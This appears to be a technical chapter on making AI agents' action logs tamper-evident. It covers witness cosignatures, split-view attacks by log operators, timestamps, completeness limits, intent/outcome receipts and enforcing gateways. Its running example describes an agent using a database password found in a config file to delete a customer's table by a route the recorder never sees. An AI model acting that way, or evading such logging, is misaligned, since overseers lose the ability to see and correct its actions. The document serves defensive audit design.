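Even a sound scheme can fail in its implementation. Journald, a logging service included in most Linux distributions, has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. It changes its key at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, describes three flaws that had been present since 2012. An attacker could invent entries for any past date and seal them with a recent key, because the verification tool did not check that the key was old enough for the entries. The tool also accepted logs with missing intervals, which let an attacker cut off the end. The third flaw made it possible to hide particular entries from filtered searches. The developers fixed the first two in version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes journald.

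Entries in the current interval are still exposed in the corrected version. The agent deleted the table at 10:02:44. If an intruder reached the machine at 10:10, the key for 10:00 to 10:15 would still be there, and the intruder could use it to rewrite r2. Changing the key after every entry limits the exposure to the time between writing an entry and erasing its key. Zhao and colleagues compute the tag as part of recording each event, because an attacker who gains full control could otherwise reach the evidence of the break-in before it was tagged.

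Erasing a key reliably is also hard. *waxseal* offers seals that change with every entry, but according to its documentation, Python programs cannot reliably wipe memory. A backup or machine snapshot could also preserve an old key, and an intruder who found A<sub>0</sub> in one could forge the entire log.

A MAC is also weak evidence between two parties who distrust each other, because anyone who can check a tag can forge one. If the customer held A<sub>0</sub>, the company could claim that the customer had invented the incriminating version of r2. Schemes based on public-key signatures avoid this problem, but their tags are usually larger.

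The most serious limit of forward-secure keys for agent logs is that they don't protect against the company, which runs the machine from the start. The company can copy A<sub>0</sub> before the first entry, let the recorder erase its own copy on schedule, and later recompute every tag for a false log. Having someone else generate A<sub>0</sub> doesn't prevent this, because the recorder needs A<sub>0</sub> to work. The keys are still useful against intruders, particularly between checkpoints.

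## Outside witnesses, and what a log without them can hide

If nobody outside has seen a checkpoint, the company can re-seal its log without r2. It renumbers the two later receipts, links the email directly to the database query, signs both receipts again and builds a tree of four:

```
r3'    number 2, contains the hash of r1
r4'    number 3, contains the hash of r3'
root'  = H(0x01 || h01 || H(0x01 || h3' || h4'))
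```

The company then signs a checkpoint for four entries. The log shows no deletion and no gap in the numbering, and it passes every check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agent records on a blockchain, concedes that append-only software doesn't remove the need to trust the company that runs it.

### Two versions of one log

If the company cannot destroy the true version, perhaps because a regulator has asked for a full account of the data loss, it can keep both versions. It gives the regulator five receipts and a five-entry checkpoint, and gives the customer four receipts and a four-entry checkpoint. This is a split view, and neither the regulator nor the customer can detect it alone.

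If the two compare checkpoints, they will see that one covers four entries and the other five. An honest log that had grown by one entry would look the same, so they need to ask the company for a consistency proof from four entries to five. In the true log, the root of the first four entries is H(0x01 || h01 || h23). The customer's checkpoint has root' instead, so the company cannot produce the proof.

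To maintain a split view, the company has to run two logs for as long as the customer and the regulator keep checking, because the customer's later checkpoints must extend the false log and the regulator's must extend the true one. If the customer and the regulator ever compared checkpoints, they would discover the split. But nothing prompts them to do so, and the customer may not even know that the regulator has a copy of the log.

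### What a witness does

A witness compares checkpoints on everyone's behalf. The company sends it each new checkpoint, and the witness countersigns only if that checkpoint extends the last one. The customer and the regulator can then check for the witness's signature instead of contacting each other to compare checkpoints.

The main public specification is the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* (tlog-witness), from a community project for cryptography specifications called C2SP. Suppose that a witness has countersigned the company's three-entry checkpoint. After r4, the company sends the witness the old size (3), the consistency proof (h2, h3, h01, h4) and the signed five-entry checkpoint. The witness then takes these steps:

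1. Look up the log by name, and refuse if the name is unknown.
2. Check the company's signature with a key the witness already holds.
3. Refuse if the new checkpoint has fewer entries than the old size.
4. Compare the old size with the witness's own record, and refuse if they differ.
5. Check the consistency proof. If the size has not changed, check that the root has not changed either.
6. Save the new checkpoint.
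7. Return a countersignature, or cosignature, that includes the time.

A company that has deleted r2 cannot complete these steps. If it presents the four-entry checkpoint as an extension of the three-entry one, it needs a consistency proof that it cannot produce. If it gives an old size of 0, as if the log were new, it needs no proof, but the witness rejects the request because it has a size of 3 on record. If it submits a replacement tree of three entries, the witness rejects that too, because the root differs from the one on record.

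The witness never sees a receipt, and the protocol requires it to keep only the latest checkpoint of each log. It may no longer have the three-entry checkpoint when a dispute begins, so the customer should save every cosigned checkpoint. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft for agent receipts and similar records, recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint they cosign.

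Witness software can fail in two subtle ways. If two requests arrive together and the witness doesn't treat steps 4 to 6 as a single operation, it can accept a longer checkpoint and then overwrite its record with a shorter one. It can also lose its records when it restarts. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to running a group of witnesses, warns that the storage supplied with its software exists only in memory. After a restart, a witness using that storage treats every log as new, so a company could submit an old checkpoint as its first.

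A companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures* (tlog-cosignature), defines a cosignature as the witness's statement that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent tree it had observed for that log. A 2022 post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that keeps public logs of digital signatures, explains that a split view can still exist, because a cosignature shows only that nobody has presented one to that witness. A witness's first cosignature for a log shows even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one. If the company removes r2 before it first contacts the witness, the witness will cosign the false log. Witnesses also cannot reveal an action that the recorder never wrote down, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves.

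For new deployments, the cosignature specification recommends the ML-DSA-44 signature scheme over Ed25519. ML-DSA-44 signatures take 2,420 bytes but are secure against quantum computers. The extra two kilobytes per checkpoint are worth it for a log that may serve as evidence ten years from now.

As of April 2026, the witness protocol did not specify how monitors, the people and programs that read logs to look for problems, should obtain checkpoints. Sigsum (2021) described an attack that shows why this matters. In such an attack, the company could still be giving the regulator the three-entry checkpoint a month after the incident, while the customer and the witness had moved on to five entries. The regulator would see a genuine cosignature and never learn about the email. Nobody would have signed anything false, so the regulator could not prove misbehaviour afterwards.

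Sigsum suggested timestamps as a remedy, and cosignatures now include them. The regulator can reject any cosignature more than a day old. An honest witness that has already recorded five entries will not give the company a new cosignature for only three.

### How many witnesses it takes

A single witness could be offline or colluding with the company, so a verifier can list n witnesses and require cosignatures from any k of them, an arrangement called a quorum.

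To pass off two versions of the log, the company needs k cosignatures on each, or 2k in total. An honest witness signs only one version, and a colluding witness signs both. With c colluding witnesses, the company can therefore collect at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c cosignatures. A split view passes if

c ≥ 2k − n.

The log stalls, because no new checkpoint can collect enough cosignatures, once n − k + 1 witnesses are offline or refuse to sign.

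| Witnesses (n) | Cosignatures required (k) | Colluders needed for a split view | Failures that stall the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring signatures from a bare majority of witnesses gives little protection. If three of five must sign, the company can show the true log to witnesses 1, 2 and 3 and the false one to 3, 4 and 5, so only witness 3 has to cheat. If only two must sign, the company can show each log to a different pair, and no witness has to cheat. Requiring all five is safest against collusion, but one broken server stops the log. Five of seven is a reasonable compromise, since it takes three colluders to defeat and the log keeps working with two witnesses offline.

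The same arithmetic applies if the company decides to remove r2 later. If k witnesses have signed a checkpoint that covers r2, the company must get k signatures for the version without r2 from the remaining n − k witnesses and any colluders.

These figures assume that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. According to another post on the Sigsum mailing list, if a log's users and its monitors trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. Sharing one witness may not be enough. If the customer requires two of A, B and C, and the regulator requires two of C, D and E, the company can meet both requirements without C and still show each of them a different tree. The simplest solution is to specify the list and the value of k in the contract.

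The witnesses also have to be independent organisations. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world host 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small, purpose-built machines. But one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and the post acknowledges that the network relies on TrustFabric's reputation alone. The 15 devices should therefore count as one witness towards a quorum. Mih likewise gives no credit for a witness that the company runs itself, calling such a witness a replica.

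In late 2026, a company would find it hard to assemble five independent, production-quality witnesses. As of April, Google offered development and staging witnesses but was still preparing its production one. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, and promises to support it until December 2029. As of November, IPng's production witness had no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a similar service and warns users to expect bugs. A company could try these witnesses now, but requiring a cosignature from every one would be unwise.

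Even with a full quorum of honest witnesses, the company could hide an entry by keeping two logs, because witnesses treat each log name separately. It could register `support-log` and `support-log-b`, enter r2 in only one, and get honest cosignatures on both. Mih acknowledges that witnessing cannot show that a log is its producer's only one. The contract should therefore also specify the log's name and public key, so that the company cannot later present a different log.

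### Timestamps, blockchains and copies

A company can also show that a root existed by a given time without a witness. The oldest method in common use is a timestamp authority that follows RFC 3161. The company sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The IETF's *RFC 9921* specifies how to attach such a token to a COSE record. In one of its two arrangements, the authority timestamps the hash of the record's signature, and the company adds the token to the record's unprotected header.

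The token shows that the checkpoint existed at that time. But the authority doesn't know which log a hash belongs to and never compares hashes with each other, so the company can have both the true root and root' timestamped at 10:05 and decide in October which one to reveal. Mih likewise writes that a witness that only timestamps a checkpoint confirms that it existed at that time, but not that it is continuous with earlier checkpoints.

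Timestamps still help because they force a dishonest company to prepare the false version early, before it knows who will complain or what other evidence will turn up. If the company thinks of removing r2 only after the customer's lawyer writes, it will have no early timestamp for the new root.

OpenTimestamps is a free service that combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and places the top hash in a Bitcoin transaction. It replaces trust in one authority with trust in Bitcoin, but a proof can take hours to complete. It also dates each log's root without comparing it with others, so an operator can still timestamp two conflicting versions of a log and show them to different auditors.

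The company can instead put its own roots on a public blockchain. This prevents parallel logs if the contract names one blockchain account and allows one root per batch, because everyone then reads the same list and would see a second root for batch 7. If the company only gives each customer a transaction number, it can use a different account for each version of the log.

A public transparency log, such as the one Sigstore runs for software signatures, is similar. The log's operator will usually accept both checkpoints as unrelated entries. Anyone who reads the log can find them, but somebody has to search for the contradiction.

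The simplest method is for the company to send every checkpoint to the customer. A commenter on Kuan's *Show HN* post (2026) about halo-record, on the forum Hacker News, argued that this makes a third-party witness unnecessary. Kuan said in reply to another commenter, who had described a similar scheme, that it turns every customer into a witness. The first commenter is right about disputes between the company and the customer, because the customer already has the signed checkpoint and the company cannot take it back. But a regulator who arrives later has no copy and must rely on the customer to share one.

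| Method | Whom the customer must trust | Cost | Effect on two parallel logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | the authority's key and clock | free or a small fee per root | dates each one |
| OpenTimestamps | the Bitcoin network | free | dates each one |
| Own roots on a blockchain | the blockchain and the service used to read it | about $2 to $7,000 per 100,000 events in batches of 100 | exposes them if everyone reads one agreed account |
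| Public transparency log | the log's operator and witnesses | often free | exposes them if somebody searches |
| Customer's own copy | nobody else | almost nothing | exposes them if recipients compare |
| Quorum of witnesses | that fewer than 2k − n witnesses collude | little, while services run on best effort | blocks them under one log name |

*Mandato* uses timestamps for a legal reason. Racioppi's basic design uses an RFC 3161 authority, but the goal is to use qualified timestamps, which come from providers that meet the requirements of the EU's eIDAS regulation. EU courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct time and that the data is unchanged, so a party who disputes the root has to show otherwise. In August 2026 the system was still under construction, and Racioppi described qualified timestamps as part of the roadmap.

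This presumption would help a customer who holds a timestamped root from the day of the incident, but it would apply equally to a second root that the company had timestamped for a false log. Racioppi expects that an auditor could verify integrity and completeness without trusting the operator. That expectation is too strong for a design that relies on timestamps alone. Witnesses would close much of the gap, and a company can use them alongside timestamps.

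### What Certificate Transparency has shown

Certificate Transparency has tested these ideas on public logs for more than a decade. Its designers expected browsers to exchange checkpoints with each other, a process called gossip, so that a log could not show different trees to different people. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why this didn't happen. Browsers have no ordinary way to find one another, and the original standard left the mechanism to a later document. The IETF worked on a mechanism but abandoned it, and the post's author knew of no browser that had implemented gossip.

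A browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log reveals which website its user is visiting. Browsers therefore rely on the log's signed promise to include the certificate. Chrome later checks a small sample of these promises against Google's own collection, so its users depend on Google to notice a broken one.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that even with gossip, a misbehaving log can hide an entry from a monitor while clients see a consistent log. It also found an attack in which a monitor uses an incorrect inclusion proof to make a harmless certificate appear to be missing. A customer therefore shouldn't accept an accusation from a monitor or witness without evidence that a third party can check.

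In practice, monitors have done most of the detection by downloading every entry, recomputing the root and comparing it with the signed checkpoint. On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, found that the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 did not produce the root the log had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer describes tracing the fault to a single entry, computing its correct hash, flipping each bit in turn and finding that one flipped bit explained the bad root. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

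The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the bad root, and finding a certificate to match the damaged hash would have been infeasible. The operator then made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites were unaffected because each certificate carries promises from several logs.

A witness that saw only checkpoints would not have caught this error, because the tree with the wrong hash grew consistently. Ayer needed the entries, which are public in Certificate Transparency but usually private in an agent log. For agent logs, somebody with access to the receipts has to recompute the roots regularly. The company also needs a plan for an accidental failure, such as closing the damaged log, keeping it readable and starting a new one with the same witnesses.

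Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases, a log failed to include a certificate it had promised to include. In four, all fatal, a log signed inconsistent checkpoints, which a deliberate split view would also produce. One operator reused a production key for a test log, and another connected a test log to the production database, which ruined two logs. The fourth case followed a botched recovery.

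One failure involved a compromised private key, but Ayer says that innocent operating mistakes, not malicious logs, have broken these guarantees in practice. Failures have continued with newer software. On 8 September 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) recorded the closure of an IPng log after a bug put wrong data at two positions in its tree. These failures show that monitors can catch errors that a log's operator isn't trying to hide, but not how often they would catch an operator who cheats carefully, because nobody can count split views that went unnoticed.

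Even a log that works correctly helps only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without Cloudflare's permission. All of them appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitoring service, but according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders, and its staff misjudged the first two reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

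A similar lapse had occurred that July, when Ayer reported data missing from Raio, one of Cloudflare's logs. Valenta (2025) replied in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's own monitor had also detected and logged the problem but had not sent an alert.

Browser makers have the power to act on such reports. Chrome can stop relying on a log, and *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, October 2025) announced clearer expectations for how operators detect and respond to incidents. Agent logs have no equivalent authority, so a customer who catches a company with two conflicting checkpoints will have to rely on the contract or go to court.

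### Which agent logs come with a witness

Few agent-log products include an outside witness by default. Kuan's halo-record leaves it off, but according to its documentation, users can turn on a witness that receives only the number of records and the newest hash in the chain. Anyone can run one. Kuan told Help Net Security in August 2026 that a hosted witness service will fund the project. The documentation had described that service in June as in early access.

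Kuan acknowledges that a witness run by the vendor doesn't help the vendor's customer. Even an independent halo-record witness can check less than one that follows the C2SP protocol, because halo-record uses a hash chain, which has no short consistency proofs. The witness can tell from a count and a hash whether the count has fallen, but not whether the new chain extends the old one. To detect a rewrite, somebody must later compare the full log with the stored hashes.

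The documentation also says that a witness provides completeness, but this is true only of records that the stored hashes cover.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports that Pipelock, a signer that runs beside the agent, had third-party witnessing on its roadmap in May but had not shipped it. Figuera's own protocol, Sello, requires a log with witness cosignatures. Tulpa's *Witness Service* guards against an agent that keeps two hash chains and shows each counterparty a different one. The service runs at Tulpa's own web address, so it is independent of the two agents but not of the company behind the protocol. An Internet-Draft on agent records (2026) provides for independent witnesses, who publish their countersignatures outside the log operator's control.

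Hard Witness advertises a quorum of independent witnesses for agent logs on its page *For AI safety institutes · AI offices · Notified bodies*. The page is sales material, so a buyer should ask who the witnesses are and whether they are separate organisations. On Hacker News, one commenter told Kuan that the main difficulty was that no big name was hosting a witness. Kuan agreed and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body should host one.

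### Late and missing checkpoints

A witness can only cosign what it receives, so receipts written since the last checkpoint are as exposed to tampering as those in an open batch. Suppose the company sends a checkpoint every hour and the agent deletes the table at 10:02. If the company says its network failed and sends its next checkpoint at 15:00, it has had almost five hours to rewrite everything after 10:00. The witness will still cosign, because the late checkpoint extends the 10:00 one.

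However, the cosignature will show the time as 15:00, so anyone who checks it can see the delay. The customer should assume that every receipt that first appears under that checkpoint could have been altered until 15:00, whatever time the receipt gives.

Witnesses can tell that a checkpoint is late only if the company has committed to a schedule. Mih requires a company that publishes checkpoints to declare the longest interval between them and make it known to every witness. Without a declared interval, the company could explain a gap by saying that the agent had been idle. The company should also publish checkpoints while the agent is idle. The C2SP protocol permits this, because a witness will cosign the same tree size and root again with a new timestamp.

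Several certificate logs broke their promises to include certificates because they accepted them faster than they could add them to the tree. Ayer therefore recommends that a log return its promise only after it has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the certificate. An agent's harness could follow a similar, stricter rule for the most serious actions. Before deleting a table, for example, it would record its intention and wait for a cosigned checkpoint. The delay would hardly matter for an action that nobody can undo, and the company could no longer use an outage after the deletion to remove the recorded intention.

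Kuan expects customers to notice if a vendor stops sending checkpoints. After Cloudflare's experience with 1.1.1.1, that seems optimistic. The customer needs a program that checks for each scheduled checkpoint and alerts a named person when one is late, and a contract that says what happens next. Several witnesses also help establish who was at fault. If four out of five received the 11:00 checkpoint, the fifth was probably offline, but if none did, the vendor has to account for the gap.

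## Actions that never enter the log

Witnesses can hold the company to the receipts it has sealed, but they know nothing about any others. If the company gives the customer a log of four receipts with no deletion in it, r2 could be missing for three reasons:

| Reason | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after sealing | The company sealed five receipts and later rebuilt the log with four | a root or checkpoint from before the change |
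| Dropped before sealing | The recorder signed r2, but the company deleted it, re-signed the later receipts and sealed four | a copy of r2, or of the original r3 or r4, that had already left the machine |
| Never recorded | The agent deleted the table without the recorder learning of it | a record that somebody else kept, such as the database's own log |

A log can pass every step of the verifier's procedure even if an action was dropped or never recorded. Its signatures, links and sequence numbers are correct, and it matches every root that an outsider holds, because no root ever covered the missing action.

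An action can go unrecorded even when everyone is honest. If the agent can run shell commands and finds a database password in a configuration file, it can delete a table over its own connection. The recorder might sign an accurate receipt showing that the agent ran `cleanup.py`, but the receipt would not mention the table, so the company may not know that anything is missing.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures for this. The action coverage rate measures how many of the relevant actions appear in the record. Record fidelity measures whether the entries hold enough detail to reconstruct those actions. An entry for a database call, for instance, lacks that detail if it omits the query. In the example, the log covers four of the five actions, or 80%. But an auditor needs another source to learn that there were five, because with the log alone the coverage would appear to be four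 out of four.

### Why the log alone can't confirm that every action complied

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that this problem has no solution inside the log. Suppose the company claims that a person approved every deletion the agent made in September. Two histories are possible:

```
history A:   read ticket, query database, send email, close ticket
log in A:    read ticket, query database, send email, close ticket

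history B:   read ticket, query database, delete table, send email, close ticket
log in B:    read ticket, query database, send email, close ticket
```

The claim is true in history A, where there were no deletions, and false in history B, where nobody approved the deletion. An auditor's rule that uses only the log has the same input in both histories, so it must give the same answer. "Supported" would be wrong in B and "contradicted" would be wrong in A, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

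Even if every entry in a company's log complies with the rules, the company could have left out a violation. The log would be identical either way, so a check that uses only the company's own records can never confirm that every action complied. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the company submitted.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

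- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may omit an action but never invents one.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them.
- The audited party can't alter or forge the independent records.
- If an independent record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
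- The audited party could have committed a violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

The last assumption matters most. It fails if every deletion has to pass through a gateway that the company doesn't control and if the auditor can read that gateway's log. History B would then leave a record in the log, and the auditor could tell the two histories apart.

The assumption about invented entries favors the company, and without it the company would be even harder to believe. The assumption about independent writers is more doubtful in practice. A firm's own auditor may reasonably treat the IT department as independent of the team that runs the agent, but the customer who lost the table has less reason to do so, since both groups work for the company.

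"Never wrong" is also a strict standard. Financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, but the proof doesn't consider audits of that kind. If the customer knew of 20 actions from other sources and found all 20 in the log, that would be real evidence, though not proof, that the log was complete.

The claim that every deletion was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. One genuine record of a deletion is enough if a complete list of approvals doesn't include that deletion.

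### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the argument to an invented law firm whose agent summarises documents from one matter and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sent it.

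Three separate systems hold the evidence. The agent keeps its own signed, hash-chained log. An authorisation server records approvals. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

An agent's log can pass verification and list three emails while the email gateway's records show four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, or its log entry may have been lost. A person may also have sent it from the same account, in which case the agent's log could be complete.

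The authorisation server has no approval for the fourth email, but the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. The verdict on this email is therefore "undecidable" until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. If the firm had given the agent an account that nobody else could use, the auditor could have ruled out a human sender from the start.

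If the authorisation server's records are complete, a different email is enough to disprove the firm's broader claim, which covers the whole of March. The agent's log and the gateway both show that the agent sent this email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval.

The case is a teaching example, and nobody ran an agent for it. In an experiment the chapter cites, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

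### What claims of completeness depend on

A log can be missing actions even when its chain is intact, although several developers say that their logs are complete. The signing library Asqav, for example, signs an action only when the software calls it, either through an adapter for one of five agent frameworks or through code that a developer adds to a function. If a function that deletes tables has neither, the deletion is never logged and the chain stays intact. Gomes Marques, who wrote the library, says in Help Net Security's *Asqav* that if someone tries to omit an entry, the chain breaks and verification fails. This is true of an entry that is already in the chain, provided that whoever removes it can't re-sign the later ones. Asqav can also sign actions offline and queue them until the connection returns, which gives whoever controls the machine time to interfere with the queue.

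*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence as "complete by construction", with a record for every decision. But an action that never reaches the policy engine gets no record, because no decision is made about it. The design also links related records, so an auditor can detect a missing record if a surviving one refers to it. These links can't reveal an action that no record refers to.

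Racioppi claims that an auditor can verify the completeness of Mandato's log without trusting the operator. Besides timestamps, this depends on every tool call passing through the Mandato proxy and on tool servers accepting connections only from it. These conditions would stop an agent from bypassing the proxy, but the operator normally configures the tool servers, and an auditor can't tell from the log whether the database also accepted a second set of credentials in September.

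Racioppi plans a good test of completeness, which is to restart the proxy and interrupt the decision service, then compare the log with the calls that the tool servers received. The target is 100%, and Racioppi would treat any gap as a defect. An auditor would also need the tool servers' records to check completeness.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) describes a gateway that enforces limits on what agents may do, and says that every executed action leaves evidence. This holds if nobody can compromise the gateway, the policy engine, the evidence store or the keys, and if no tool accepts commands from anywhere else. These assumptions are reasonable when the threat is a hijacked agent, which is the case Muruaga considers. In the customer's dispute, however, the company controls all four components, so the customer has to trust it not to compromise them.

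### Counters, empty batches and paired receipts

Some additions to a log can make an otherwise unnoticed omission show up as a gap. They all require the recorder to receive some information about the action, so they help most when the omission is accidental or the operator has already sent part of the record elsewhere.

A counter can help reveal missing actions if the component that assigns the numbers is not the one that might lose the receipt. Suppose the harness numbers each tool call when the model issues it, and a separate recorder signs the receipts. If the recorder's queue overflows and loses call 2, the log jumps from 1 to 3. In *Right to History*, by contrast, the recorder assigns the number when it writes the entry, so the numbers stay consecutive even when actions fail to reach it.

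Empty batches sealed on a schedule help reveal when the recorder was switched off, as do checkpoints sent while the agent is idle. But an empty batch shows only that the recorder was running and received nothing. The company could produce a whole day of them by disconnecting the agent from the recorder.

Paired receipts are more useful for serious actions. Before the agent deletes the table, the recorder writes an intent receipt, i2. Once the database replies, it writes an outcome receipt, o2, which contains the hash of i2:

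```
i2   10:02:43   operation 118: about to delete table, hash of the arguments
o2   10:02:44   operation 118: database reported success, hash of i2
```

If somebody drops o2, i2 is left unpaired, and an auditor knows which operation to ask about. To hide the deletion completely, the company has to drop both, which it can't do unnoticed if the harness waited for witnesses to cosign a checkpoint covering i2 before acting.

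*Right to History* uses a similar pair of log entries for actions that need a person's approval. The recorder logs the request before the action, then logs the person's response, even if it is a refusal. In eight test runs, logging a request took a median of 0.75 milliseconds, and the whole sequence for an approved action took about 3 milliseconds, excluding the person's decision time.

### A crash between intent and outcome

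Suppose the machine loses power just after the recorder stores i2. When it restarts, the recorder finds an intent with no outcome. The log looks the same whether the power failed before the harness sent the command, while the database was processing it, or after the database had deleted the table but before the recorder stored the reply.

The recorder therefore has to query the database. If the table still exists, the deletion did not take effect. If the table is gone, the agent probably deleted it, but somebody else could have done so during the outage. The database's own log can show who deleted it, especially if the harness attached the operation number to the command. For an email, the recorder would have to check whether the mail server accepted a message with that identifier.

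The recorder should then write a new receipt with the outcome, marked as the result of a check after a restart. If the outcome can't be determined, the receipt should list it as unknown. The harness should not repeat an action merely because its outcome is missing, since that could, for example, pay somebody twice.

Systems that write only one receipt per action have to choose whether to write it before or after acting, and a crash affects them differently:

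| When the crash happens | One receipt, written before | One receipt, written after | Intent and outcome receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recorder stores anything | no deletion, no receipt | no deletion, no receipt | no deletion, no receipt |
| After the "before" receipt, but before the deletion | receipt for a deletion that never happened | no deletion, no receipt | open intent, table still there |
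| After the deletion, but before the "after" receipt | correct receipt | deletion with no receipt | open intent, table gone |
| After all receipts | correct receipt | correct receipt | matched pair |

*Right to History* normally records an action after it runs, while Muruaga's gateway records it before. Recording first is clearly better for an audit, because an investigator can check whether a recorded deletion happened but has nothing to check if the deletion was never recorded. The single receipt must record only that the gateway authorised the action, since a receipt stating that the action happened would be false if a crash prevented it.

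### A gateway that acts only after storing the record

Muruaga's gateway sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, a policy engine checks six conditions, including the agent's identity, its permissions, any approval the call needs and whether the evidence store is reachable. If the call passes, the gateway commits a record to the store before it lets the call run. If the store is unreachable, the gateway refuses the call.

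The guarantee depends on the gateway committing the record before it acts. If the gateway only checks that the store is reachable, the store could fail a moment later and the action could go unrecorded.

Muruaga tested the design in 99 scenarios, including some in which the store failed during a session, and all had the expected result. In a separate set of attacks, the gateway refused to act while the store was down. Muruaga designed both sets of tests, and they cover only calls that reach the gateway.

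The policy check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile time of 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop-class processor. In two further runs with other programs running, the 99th percentile was 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds, and it reached 0.66 in individual repetitions. These figures exclude writing to the evidence store, which the completeness guarantee depends on. *Right to History* reports times that include writing to local storage, at about 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. A remote store would add network time, but a few milliseconds would rarely matter next to a call to a language model.

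The larger drawback is that the agent also stops when the log is down. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, which covers a toolkit for governing agents, instead requires that recording not block the critical path, but it also requires the system to capture every relevant event. These requirements conflict when the store is down for longer than the system can hold events in memory, or when the machine crashes with events still waiting to be recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise let actions continue without anchoring when the blockchain is unavailable.

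A company could reasonably treat actions differently depending on their consequences. While the log store is down, the support agent could still read tickets, with the receipts queued on disk, but it should not delete tables or send payments.

The gateway would still miss the deletion by `cleanup.py`, because the script connects to the database directly.

### Recording at the level of the operating system

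The recorder in *Right to History* is an ordinary program that doesn't capture actions inside the operating system, although the paper calls it a kernel. The agent carries out a command itself and then submits a report with the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The recorder checks the report's format but not whether the hashes refer to real content. If a hijacked agent deletes a database table and submits no report, the log has no record of the deletion.

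The paper's completeness guarantee covers actions that the agent submits, is permitted to take, and has enough budget to carry out. To test this guarantee, the researcher submitted 20 actions. The recorder logged all 15 permitted ones and rejected the five forbidden ones without logging them. This confirms that the program handles the actions it receives, but the test can't detect actions that are never submitted.

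Leaving out rejected attempts is a poor choice for an audit log, because repeated attempts to reach forbidden tables may be an early sign that someone has hijacked the agent. The paper argues that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which limits probing. In the sequence it describes, however, the recorder rejects a forbidden action before the step that deducts from the budget. The paper suggests logging rejections as an optional extension.

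Linux can record activity at the operating-system level with auditd or with tools based on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. These tools can record when any process opens a file or starts a program, whether or not the agent reports it. But they would usually show that a process connected to the database, not that it deleted `orders_acme`. *Right to History* also notes that an administrator can edit auditd's text logs without leaving evidence. It proposes comparing agents' reports with system calls, and treats matching the two as a separate research problem.

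An operating-system recorder also records only what happens on its own machine. If the agent calls a cloud service to delete the table, the deletion happens on a computer that the recorder doesn't monitor.

### Hardware attestation of the recorder

None of these designs stops the operator from running a modified recorder that drops r2. Hardware attestation is meant to expose such a recorder. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer can compare that hash with the hash of a recorder whose code experts have examined.

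TRACE is a common format for such evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, had developed it together. A TRACE record includes the hardware measurement, hashes of the policy and the tool transcript, and the number of tool calls.

The reference gateway, *cMCP*, produces these records in three stages. At startup, it ties the policy's hash to the hardware's signed report. Inside the sealed area, it then checks each tool call and adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, it signs a record with a key that never leaves the sealed area. In later documentation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the startup measurement also covers the gateway's code and configuration.

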